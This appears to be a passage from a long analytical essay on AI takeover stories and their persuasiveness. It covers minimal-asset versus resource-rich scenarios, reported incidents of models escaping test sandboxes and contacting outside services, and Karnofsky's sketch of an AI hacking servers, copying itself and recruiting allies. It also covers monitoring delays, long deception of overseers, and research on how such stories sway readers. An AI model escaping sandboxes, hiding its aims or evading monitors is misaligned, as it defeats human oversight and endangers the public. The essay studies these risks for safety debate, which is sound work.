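During 2026, however, AI companies began to disconnect some of their models. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. In response, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs of one kind of training on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

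On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring system noticed within fifteen minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the run. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since added two independent layers of blocking and a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

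OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. In *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, Kitson (2026) reports that the company doesn't yet consider complete isolation feasible, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Both companies therefore have a policy of keeping resources away from their AIs again, at least before release.

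Resource-rich stories can't show that a policy of isolating AIs would fail. If nobody gives the AIs factories, accounts and political influence, the plot of *AI 2027* stops before the handover. Monotonicity implies only that an AI with nothing does no better than the same AI with plenty. That puts an upper limit on the poorer AI's chances, but someone who thinks isolation will fail needs a lower limit, which a minimal-asset story at least tries to provide.

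The September incident is some evidence for the first step of such a story. The company's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A model then found a way out that its owners had overlooked, as escape stories have long predicted. But it used this access to ask a chatbot questions, and the monitoring system caught it. Getting a message out is much easier than obtaining money and hardware and keeping them hidden.

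OpenAI later ordered its strongest models to try to break through its barriers. Some escaped from their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which they run, by exploiting flaws that the company has since helped to fix. Kitson reports that OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt, but accepts that more powerful models may find unknown weaknesses. Tests like these can find weak barriers, but the barriers that survive may still fail against a much stronger model.

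In an appendix to his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky also tells a minimal-asset story. He asks what would happen if people held back, moving slowly and using only a tiny share of the world's computers for human-level AI. He describes this situation with Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could hack enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and start earning money. The allies could then rent more and more hardware, and to outsiders they might look like ordinary people running a trading business.

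He adds that an AI in this position would in many ways be more dangerous, because it would have little competition. Suppose, with invented figures, that an escaped AI manages to run 30,000 copies of itself. If people are running 300 million supervised copies, the escaped copies equal 0.01% of that number, but if people have restricted themselves to 3 million, they equal 1%. Whether this makes the escaped copies more dangerous depends on whether the supervised ones are loyal, since the restriction leaves people with far fewer defenders if they are and far fewer enemies if they are not.

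Yudkowsky and Soares also want to withhold resources from AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, they propose an international treaty under which inspectors would monitor large collections of GPUs and people without a licence could own only a few, perhaps fewer than ten. They would also ban research that makes powerful AI possible with less hardware. This is much more drastic than disconnecting a model during training, since it tries to keep anyone from building the AI at all. They don't think confining a superintelligence after building it would work, and their minimal-asset stories are part of the reason.

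Even if the stories are right, withholding resources from an AI can still help. An AI that would be dangerous only with a large budget is safer without one, while the stories are about AIs capable enough to win with no budget. If people knew roughly how capable an AI must be to do that, they could rely on isolation only for AIs below that threshold. Nobody knows yet where the threshold is, so a company can't tell how long its precautions will be enough.

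Isolation also has drawbacks for companies, and the economic argument suggests that they won't accept them for long. OpenAI plans to keep its restriction on training until it has better security, but it already reconnects each model to the internet when staff start to use it. A model that fails to escape during training may only need to behave well until it is reconnected.

### A dangerous AI that needs little hardware

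All of these resource-rich stories assume that AI becomes useful before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, so that people have both a reason and the time to give it things. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, disagrees. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that superintelligence will probably come from a new kind of AI that learns more as the brain does, and not from today's large language models. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities.)

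Byrnes bases this largely on the human brain, which runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb. People have learned to do particle physics and build companies, although their brains did not evolve for either. He infers that there is a fairly simple learning method that researchers haven't yet found, and that it would need far less hardware than today's most advanced models. He thinks that once an AI using it did anything impressive, superintelligence might be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, in which AIs do the equivalent of millions of person-years of research to make the same progress.

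If Byrnes is right, the first dangerous AI might have no customers and no record of useful work, and it might belong to a small team that had not realised what it had made. Starting with few assets would then be a reasonable forecast as well as a handicap assumed for the sake of argument. The argument from the minimal-asset story would also no longer need to be a fortiori or rely on monotonicity, because premise 1 would apply to real AIs directly.

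If AI needed little computing power, withholding resources from it would also be harder. Regulators can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but they would struggle to find a dangerous AI that ran on a few ordinary machines. An escaped copy could multiply on almost any hardware it rented or broke into.

There are good reasons to doubt the forecast. Nobody has found the method, and the brain's efficiency shows only that such a method exists, not how long it will take to find. The brain also evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so a simple account of how adults learn may leave out much of what makes that learning possible. Large language models have become far more capable than many sceptics expected, and companies have already given them a great deal of access. If the first dangerous AI is one of these models, it will need expensive hardware and will probably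 have many users before it can take over. Someone undecided between the two forecasts has a reason to keep both kinds of story.

### The stories compared

The table shows how the stories differ. The third column lists the capability the AIs need for the story to work, and the fourth lists the main human mistake.

| Story | Starting assets | Capability required | What humans must do wrong | Objection it answers | Assumption it depends on |
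|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* | Its keepers' hardware and internet access | Far above any human organisation | Build the AI and trust confinement to hold it | "Keep it poor and isolated" | Intelligence can make up for missing resources |
| Karnofsky on Cold Takes | Enough hardware for hundreds of millions of copies | About that of a skilled person, for each copy | Run huge numbers of AIs without knowing their aims | "Only a superintelligence could win" | The AIs cooperate against humans |
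| *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues | Data centres, then factories and political influence | Well above human by the time of the handover | Ignore a warning for fear of a rival | "Nobody would put it in charge" | A misaligned AI can keep people's trust |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Ordinary jobs throughout society | Enough to replace people in most roles | Let institutions stop needing people | "AIs won't try to seize power" | Institutions neglect people they don't need |
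| Byrnes's *Foom & Doom* | A small team's hardware | Superintelligence, soon after the first impressive results | Develop a new method before knowing how to control it | "Weaker AIs will warn us first" | Researchers find a far more efficient way to learn |

The assumptions in the last column are all different, so a critic who refutes one still has four to deal with. This makes the danger as a whole harder to dismiss, but it doesn't make every story likely. Some of the stories compete, because superintelligence can't arrive both before AI has changed the economy and after AIs have spent years taking over people's jobs. Someone who gives *Foom & Doom* a high probability has to give *Gradual Disempowerment* a lower one as an account of how people first lose control.

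A story can also combine an AI that starts with almost nothing and other AIs that already have access to resources. Suppose companies have given language models access to their accounts, code and robots, and then a stronger, new kind of AI appears in a small laboratory. It might take over the language models and everything they can reach. Companies that limited what their present agents could do would therefore also limit what the new AI could steal.

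## Whether the story makes the danger look implausible

A takeover story can contain a sound argument and still make people less worried. Someone who finds Sable's escape ridiculous may decide that AI takeover is ridiculous too. It takes experiments to find out whether ordinary readers draw that conclusion, which is a separate question from whether it logically follows.

### How detail affects probability

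Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people break this rule when the two things fit together well. They described a woman named Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and bright, and had cared deeply about social justice as a philosophy student. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

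People made the same mistake about the future. On average, one group of students gave a 2.2% chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people in 1983. Another group gave a 3.1% chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. Professional forecasters also made this mistake. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, while another gave 0.47% to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break.

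Adding a cause made the event easier to understand, and people apparently took this as a sign that it was more likely. Detail can therefore make a takeover story more convincing than it should be. A reader who would dismiss the bare claim that an AI will gain control of the world may find it more believable if the AI does so through an engineered pandemic, even though that version must be less probable.

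The rule limits the probability of the story, not of takeover in general. In a lottery that is sure to draw one of its million tickets, each ticket will almost certainly lose, yet one will win. Sable's exact path could likewise have a probability close to zero even if takeover by some path was likely. The comparison helps advocates only up to a point, because nothing guarantees that any of the imaginable paths to takeover would succeed.

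A reader who finds the story far-fetched should ask which parts seem that way. It hardly matters whether Galvanic runs Sable for sixteen hours or twenty. But if a reader doubts that any AI could hide its aims for three years, that doubt also counts against *AI 2027* and most other takeover stories, because they need a long deception.

The amount of luck in the plot is also evidence of how hard takeover would be. Yudkowsky has thought about takeover for more than twenty years, so if his best story needs one fortunate accident after another, takeover may be harder than the reader had assumed. This inference is weaker because the writer chose to start the AI with very little, and such an AI will need more luck than one with a budget. Lucky breaks that have nothing to do with this handicap still count as evidence that takeover is hard.

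*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concedes that such stories can become "more detailed than the evidence warrants" and recommends examining the steps separately: what could start the failure, what would spread it, what would hinder it, how the survivors and their institutions would cope, and what would make recovery impossible. Studies of industrial accidents and of linked power and communication networks show that failures can spread from one system to another, but the claim that humanity would never recover is much stronger and needs its own evidence.

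### Stories in place of evidence

Some critics think the stories stand in for missing evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that nearly every chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens with a parable or consists entirely of one. By their count, the chapter on why AIs will acquire strange goals spends about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 on an imaginary chatbot named Mink, and it contains almost no empirical research. They compare the book's reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody would believe it without specific evidence. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and mention that others accuse them of helping to destroy the world, so they have a stake in whether the danger is seen as real.

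Yudkowsky and Soares had already said, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the arguments in Part I, rather than the story, are "what ultimately carry the case". Those arguments are about why AIs would have alien goals and the power to pursue them. Pointing to Part I is a good answer to anyone who rejects the book because Sable's plot is unlikely, but it doesn't answer Barnett and colleagues, who find the same shortage of evidence there.

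Under a repost of their essay, commenters objected that a logical argument can be a reason for concern even without data. One argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are far more capable, so its absence in current models proves little. That is true, but someone could use the same reply to defend any prediction about future AIs against any observation of current ones.

One coherent story, even a fictional one, is enough to refute the claim that a program without hands could never affect the physical world. But no story can establish that an AI would probably want to take over or would probably succeed.

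The claim that many routes lead to takeover is the part of the theory most open to the charge of being unfalsifiable, because an advocate can always replace a refuted route with another. But researchers can test the steps that many routes share, such as hiding aims from monitors, raising money and recruiting strangers. If AIs that were far better than people at most work kept failing at these steps, the claim would become very hard to defend.

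### Why a lower bound sounds like a best case

The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out in 1975 that listeners expect a speaker to give as much relevant information as the occasion calls for, so they draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. In his example, a teacher recommends a former pupil for a philosophy job by writing only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he attended tutorials regularly. A reader will conclude that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

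People who ask how an AI could take over the world usually expect to hear the most likely way. If the answer involves a few emails to laboratories and a microscopic factory, they may well assume the advocate has no more plausible story. Yudkowsky called that plot a lower bound, but someone who misses the phrase, or doesn't know what it means, will think it is the most plausible one he has.

Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found in 2011 that people can think a prediction less likely after hearing one weak point in its favour than after hearing nothing. Brown University (2011), where they worked, called this the "weak evidence effect". In one experiment, shortly before the 2010 American congressional elections, some participants learned that the *Denver Post* had endorsed a Republican candidate in a close Colorado race, while others learned nothing (New Hampshire Public Radio,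 2013). Participants could take a guaranteed $10 or bet on the Republicans winning the House of Representatives, which would pay $30. According to The Phoenix's *The "Weak Evidence Effect"*, those who knew about the endorsement were less likely to bet on the Republicans, who went on to win.

*Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* quotes another of their questions, about whether at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. People gave lower estimates if they had first read about a $250 tax credit for buying such a car. But other people, who saw only the sentence about the tax credit, rated it as a reason to expect more of these cars.

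Psychologists disagree about why weak evidence can backfire. Fernbach and his co-authors thought that people concentrate on the one weak cause they are shown and forget about the others. They also ran an experiment to rule out the explanation that Grice's theory suggests. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) revived that explanation. In its model, listeners treat evidence as something a person has chosen to show them, and weak evidence backfires only if they expect the speaker to be making the strongest case available. Ulrike Hahn and her co-authors offer a similar account of faint praise, in which positive information lowers a listener's opinion of someone when the listener believes the speaker had nothing better to say.

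A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that AI takeover is a serious danger. She believes an advocate would have a strong argument 80% of the time if it were, and 20% of the time if it weren't. The advocate tells her only a far-fetched story, so she concludes that he has no strong argument. Her estimate then falls to

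(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

Her reasoning is sound, but she has misunderstood what the advocate was doing. If he had told her that he was deliberately describing the hardest case, she would have inferred nothing from his silence about easier ones, and her estimate would have stayed at 50% or risen.

The best remedy therefore depends on which psychologists are right. If listeners are drawing conclusions about the speaker, a sentence explaining the handicap should prevent most of the damage. If they are forgetting the other causes, the advocate would do better to describe several routes. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their supplement that ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing than one, but that they did not have the time or space to write them.

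### How easily people can picture it

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without a reason to expect it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record. Some students in each experiment also had to explain the imagined result, but this made no further difference.

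Trying to imagine an event that is hard to picture can instead make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, reprinted from 1985) first reviews studies like Carroll's, including one in which homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. For their own experiment, Sherman and colleagues invented a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it. Students who tried to imagine vaguer symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read the description.

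Easily imagined examples also seem to affect serious decisions. In experiments reported in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors considered a murder case in which the defendant said a DNA match was a coincidence. They gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

Most readers can picture Sable doing freelance work, running scams or befriending lonely people, but few can picture a molecular factory, and trying to might make the whole story seem less likely. If so, the handicap makes the story harder to believe, because an AI with no industry of its own needs some extraordinary means of getting one. Readers can more easily picture an AI taking over a company's ordinary robots.

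How easily people can picture an event is a poor guide to whether it will happen. Yudkowsky and Soares say the danger feels more real to some people once they vividly imagine a particular path to ruin. Carroll's results suggest that vividly imagining it would have much the same effect even if the danger were not real.

### Tests of warnings about AI

No experiment appears to have compared a minimal-asset story with a resource-rich one. Several recent studies measuring how people respond to warnings about AI, or to detailed stories about other risks, give some idea of what such a comparison might find.

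Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards the readers took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to takeover. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control and testing before and after the reading, which may partly explain the result on testing. Still, the excerpts clearly did not improve these readers' opinion of AI.

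*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear Soares discuss the book at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and objections for much longer. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

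This is weak evidence about the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their estimates were already about ten times the 5% median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. There was no comparison group, and some may have given higher answers because they had just listened to the man asking the questions. The study also measured the effect of a general argument and a discussion, not of Sable's story.

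A much larger test found that existential risk is a poor way to move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk came last.

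That ranking doesn't show people found the danger implausible. Someone could believe that AI might kill everybody and still be more willing to sign a petition about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. They suspect takeover stories, including *AI 2027* as well as those about swarms of nanomachines, feel unreal because nobody has experienced anything like them. If they are right, giving the AI more resources at the start wouldn't be enough to make the story feel real.

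*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts one of four texts. These included a summary of the dangers by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Random assignment makes this a better design than a survey at a public talk. But the texts differ in author, argument and style, so a difference in the experts' reactions couldn't be attributed to the resources that an AI starts with.

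The most useful evidence on detail comes from two experiments that were not about AI risk. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories about their own lives with help from an AI system. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story was that cuts to science funding had left the writer waiting 14 months for a medical specialist. Many participants said this detail worked, but it was also among the most common complaints. It helped some people picture the consequences and gave others a specific claim to reject.

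In the other experiment, with 894 participants, the writers imagined a cyberattack on satellites. Of 78 substantive complaints, 29 were about implausibility, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Even so, the writers ended up more supportive of spending on satellite security than people who had read an expert's story about a similar attack, a moderate difference of about half a standard deviation. A story can therefore strike quite a few people as far-fetched and still move the average reader the way its author wants. However, Ashkinaze and colleagues measured opinions immediately afterwards, and their participants had helped to write the stories, which may make people more forgiving.

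An experiment could give three groups of readers nearly the same takeover story. The AI would start with nothing in the first version and with a company's money and computers in the second. In the third, it would also start with nothing, but the text would explain that this was a deliberate handicap. All three groups would then estimate the chance that a well-supplied AI could take over. If the first group gave lower estimates than the third, that would be good evidence that readers mistake the lower bound for a best case.

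### What reviewers made of Sable

Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, thinks the Sable story makes the danger harder to believe. In his Astral Codex Ten review, he lists the plot's twists, including the sixteen-hour deadline, the stolen cryptocurrency, the human admirers and the biological weapons. He says each one gives readers a chance to answer "I dunno, sounds kind of crazy". He would prefer science fiction in which everything seems eerily normal given the technology.

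He objects most to the technique that starts the plot, which lets Sable become much more intelligent by running on more chips at once. He thinks it looks like a device invented to turn a safe AI into a dangerous one overnight. He suggests the story is so dramatic partly because Yudkowsky and Soares really expect such a sudden change, and partly because they are still answering critics from 2005 and so want Sable to earn its power through daring exploits before anyone hands power to it.

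In *More Was Possible*, Collier also objects to the sudden leap. She grants that some elements of the story sound plausible but says that the book depends on AI progressing very rapidly from below human level to far above it, an idea it covers in two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of her review by denying that his arguments depend on such rapid progress. She remains unconvinced, because if progress is gradual, people should have more than one chance to learn how to control AI.

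In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects to how the humans in the story behave. Nobody at Galvanic does any real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt Sable without question, intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Kraus considers this unrealistic, and even less likely in a world with AIs as capable as Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares meant Galvanic's caution as a handicap for Sable, but it can't make their argument more persuasive to readers who don't notice it.

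The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* writes that it "never seemed implausible" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and compares human plans for containing one to a cookie raid by a group of five-year-olds. Small children can't tell which clues will give them away to an adult, and they are astonished when a parent works out what happened from a pool of superglue on the floor. The reviewer recommends the book to anyone who doubts this part of the argument, but thinks the weakest part of its case is the idea that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight.

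Alexander, Collier and the reviewer in The Argument doubt the speed of Sable's rise more than its lack of money, so they would probably not like the story much better if Sable began with a large bank account. A richer start would remove some of the twists Alexander lists, because an AI that already had customers' money and hardware wouldn't need to steal cryptocurrency or hide on rented machines. All of these reviewers had already thought about AI risk, so readers new to the subject may react differently.

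### The authors' account

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that their story is unlikely to come true as written, since every detail is another opportunity to be wrong. They say they set it in the near future mainly because this was easier to write. They call the result "more plausible, and thus less realistic", because they expect the real future to be full of strange accidents that would spoil a novel. A description of social media, globalisation and obesity would have sounded absurd to people in 1925, most of whom had never driven a car or listened to a radio.

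They also give a recent example in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an imagined headline in which Galvanic releases a pornographic cartoon companion and wins a military contract while its chatbot is calling itself Adolf Hitler. They say readers would not have believed it, but all of this had really happened with Elon Musk's company xAI and its chatbot Grok.

These examples are a good reason not to reject a prediction merely because it sounds odd, but they don't justify accepting one, since most odd predictions are false. People in 1925 would have been right to disbelieve nearly every strange story about the next century, including many that were no stranger than what actually happened.

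Yudkowsky and Soares invite readers who find Sable unconvincing to write their own story in which everything goes well. They say that such stories usually make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise is useful because a happy ending needs assumptions too, but it is not a neutral test when the people who expect disaster also judge what counts as unrealistic.

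### Whether to sound less like science fiction

Advocates of AI safety have argued for years about how much strangeness to leave in takeover stories. In the comments on *AGI Ruin*, one reader who doubted that nanotechnology would work suggested leading with ordinary routes to takeover. The argument doesn't need nanotechnology, so the reader saw no point in making newcomers accept it first. Another commenter replied that if people can't discuss things that sound like science fiction, "then we just die", because AI is a technology for inventing further technologies.

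The second commenter thought that presenting normal ideas first and saving the weird ones for people already committed would be manipulative, and also impractical because anyone can read the weird ideas online. Astute listeners would notice that they were getting a weaker argument chosen because it sounded respectable, and might stop trusting the people who gave it. A research field that grew by sounding normal might also find it hard to change course later.

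The two readers' positions were closer than they first appeared. The first wanted to introduce strange beliefs gently, not conceal them, and the second was willing to focus on other routes as long as nanotechnology got a mention. The charge of dishonesty applies only to people who expect a disaster through nanotechnology and don't say so. Christiano expects AI to cause trouble in more boring ways first, so he isn't hiding anything by talking about those.

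Advocates can also avoid some of the trouble by noticing whether they are being asked how an AI *would* take over or how it *could*. The first question calls for a prediction, and the honest answer may be that nobody can foresee the plans of a much more intelligent opponent. If the listener instead wants to know whether a takeover is possible, examples of what human criminals and hackers already do will be easier to believe than an unknown technology.

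Familiar examples could also make people feel safe once they have worked out how to stop the one attack they have heard about. Kraus uses the Sable story to look for defences. Galvanic could have paid more attention when Sable began to think in a language its monitors couldn't interpret, AI companies could guard their models' weights better, and biological laboratories could tighten their security. Cheap language models could check everything an AI writes for signs of malice.

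Much of this is sensible, and better protection of the weights would hinder the AI in most escape stories. Yudkowsky and Soares tried to discourage false confidence by mentioning many options that Sable doesn't use, but readers remember what happens in a plot better than what might have happened. If every laboratory refused suspicious orders, Sable would find it harder to start a pandemic, but it could still steal, blackmail and recruit as easily.

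## Whether the story draws attention from AI already in use

Even people who believe a takeover story may object that it takes attention or effort away from other AI dangers. This objection has two forms. The common form is that any talk of takeover distracts from the harm AI already does through bias, surveillance and job loss. The narrower form is that stories about an AI escaping with nothing distract from the danger of AIs that people have already equipped. If the common form is right, *AI 2027* is as much a distraction as the Sable story. If only the narrower form is right, *AI 2027* helps correct the problem, because in it people give the AI the factories it needs.

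### The case for talking about present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which takes its name from the informal title of their 2021 paper on large language models. They objected that the letter addressed imaginary minds and none of the harms already under way. In their view, companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media were reproducing oppression and polluting the supply of information, and a few people were gaining too much power. They wrote that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

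Gebru and colleagues also argue that talk of powerful digital minds makes software look like an agent, when the people who build it are responsible for it. They want laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model designs. This criticism only partly fits the minimal-asset stories, because Yudkowsky and Soares also blame the companies and want governments to stop them.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes the common form of the claim about both *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *AI 2027*. He argues that such works divert funding and policy attention, let dominant firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and encourage the public to accept present harms in order to avoid an apocalypse. He also argues that nothing resembling the predicted danger has been observed, but this is already out of date because he wrote before the OpenAI break-out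 of July 2026. His complaint about attention requires only that takeover be less certain or less urgent than the harms it draws attention from.

Critics were still making the claim in September 2026. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that when AI insiders warn of extinction, they are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, considers people less reliable as commentators because they work in the industry. Both arguments give reasons to distrust the people who issue the warnings, but finding out whether the warnings distract anyone requires experiments and records.

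### What happens to people who read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common form of the claim on individuals in three online experiments. There were 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to make them uniform.

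Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
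|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the third study found a slight rise. The third study was the better test, because each participant rated every outcome in a category rather than one chosen at random. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the headlines probably didn't lower that rating by more than about 0.2 points. However, it had no British participants, and the fall in the second study could have been real among British people.

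Participants in the third study also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about jobs also moved people more than those about extinction. No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment by Hoes and Gilardi.

Some people have overstated the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

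### Budgets, news coverage and laws

People can rate every danger as serious in a survey, but an agency has to divide a limited budget among them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency has 20 inspectors, all working on bias and surveillance. If alarm about takeover leads the legislature to fund 50 inspectors, and 26 of them work on takeover, the number working on present harms rises to 24, even though their share of the staff falls from 100% to 48%. If the legislature funds no more inspectors and the agency moves eight of its 20 to takeover, the number working on present harms falls to 12. The public could give the same survey answers in both cases.

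*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly accepts that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but considers the question open for funding, expertise, regulation and political agenda-setting. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Participants in the experiments also read five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for a year.

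News coverage gives little support to the common claim that takeover stories draw attention from AI already in use. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the negative effects of AI reported in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In the American articles, 37.3% covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, 31.1% covered malicious use, and 20.0% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. An article could count in several categories. The last category includes ordinary faults as well as dangerous capabilities, so the share covering takeover must have been smaller. But the sample left out articles behind paywalls, and we can't tell from these totals how much coverage present harms would have had if nobody had mentioned extinction.

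In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct and test the critics' argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. On their reading, critics think it does so by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

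Swoboda and colleagues find the causal claims especially weak. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives have long dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 because it produced inaccurate and biased pictures, so companies still worry about present harms that embarrass them. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded, covered bias, fraud and job losses. The British government's AI Safety Summit concentrated on existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues think that is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits discuss global warming more than local air pollution.

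One of their examples is now somewhat weaker. They point out that California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk while signing others on deepfakes, but California has since enacted Senate Bill 53, which covers loss of control over AI. Politicians are therefore more willing to legislate about such dangers than the veto suggested, though passing this law doesn't prove that they neglected other dangers.

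Swoboda and colleagues judge the distraction claim "largely unsupported" but concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, a company might remove biased and toxic material from its training data, which would reduce present harms but not existential risk. Risto Uuk, one of the seven co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Gebru and colleagues attacked. The paper's evidence doesn't establish causation either. It cites steady or growing interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it, but both might have grown faster without competition from existential risk.

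### Keeping an AI in, or limiting what people give it

The narrower claim is that stories about an AI escaping compete for attention with stories about an AI entrusted with power. Escape stories lead readers to think about the boundary around the AI, and so about isolating its computers, guarding its weights and looking for stolen copies on rented machines. Stories about entrusted power lead readers to ask what the AI may do with its owner's approval, such as which accounts it can use and which decisions a person must confirm, and whether the business could carry on without it. A bank that thought only about escape could guard a model's weights perfectly and still let the model approve its own payments.

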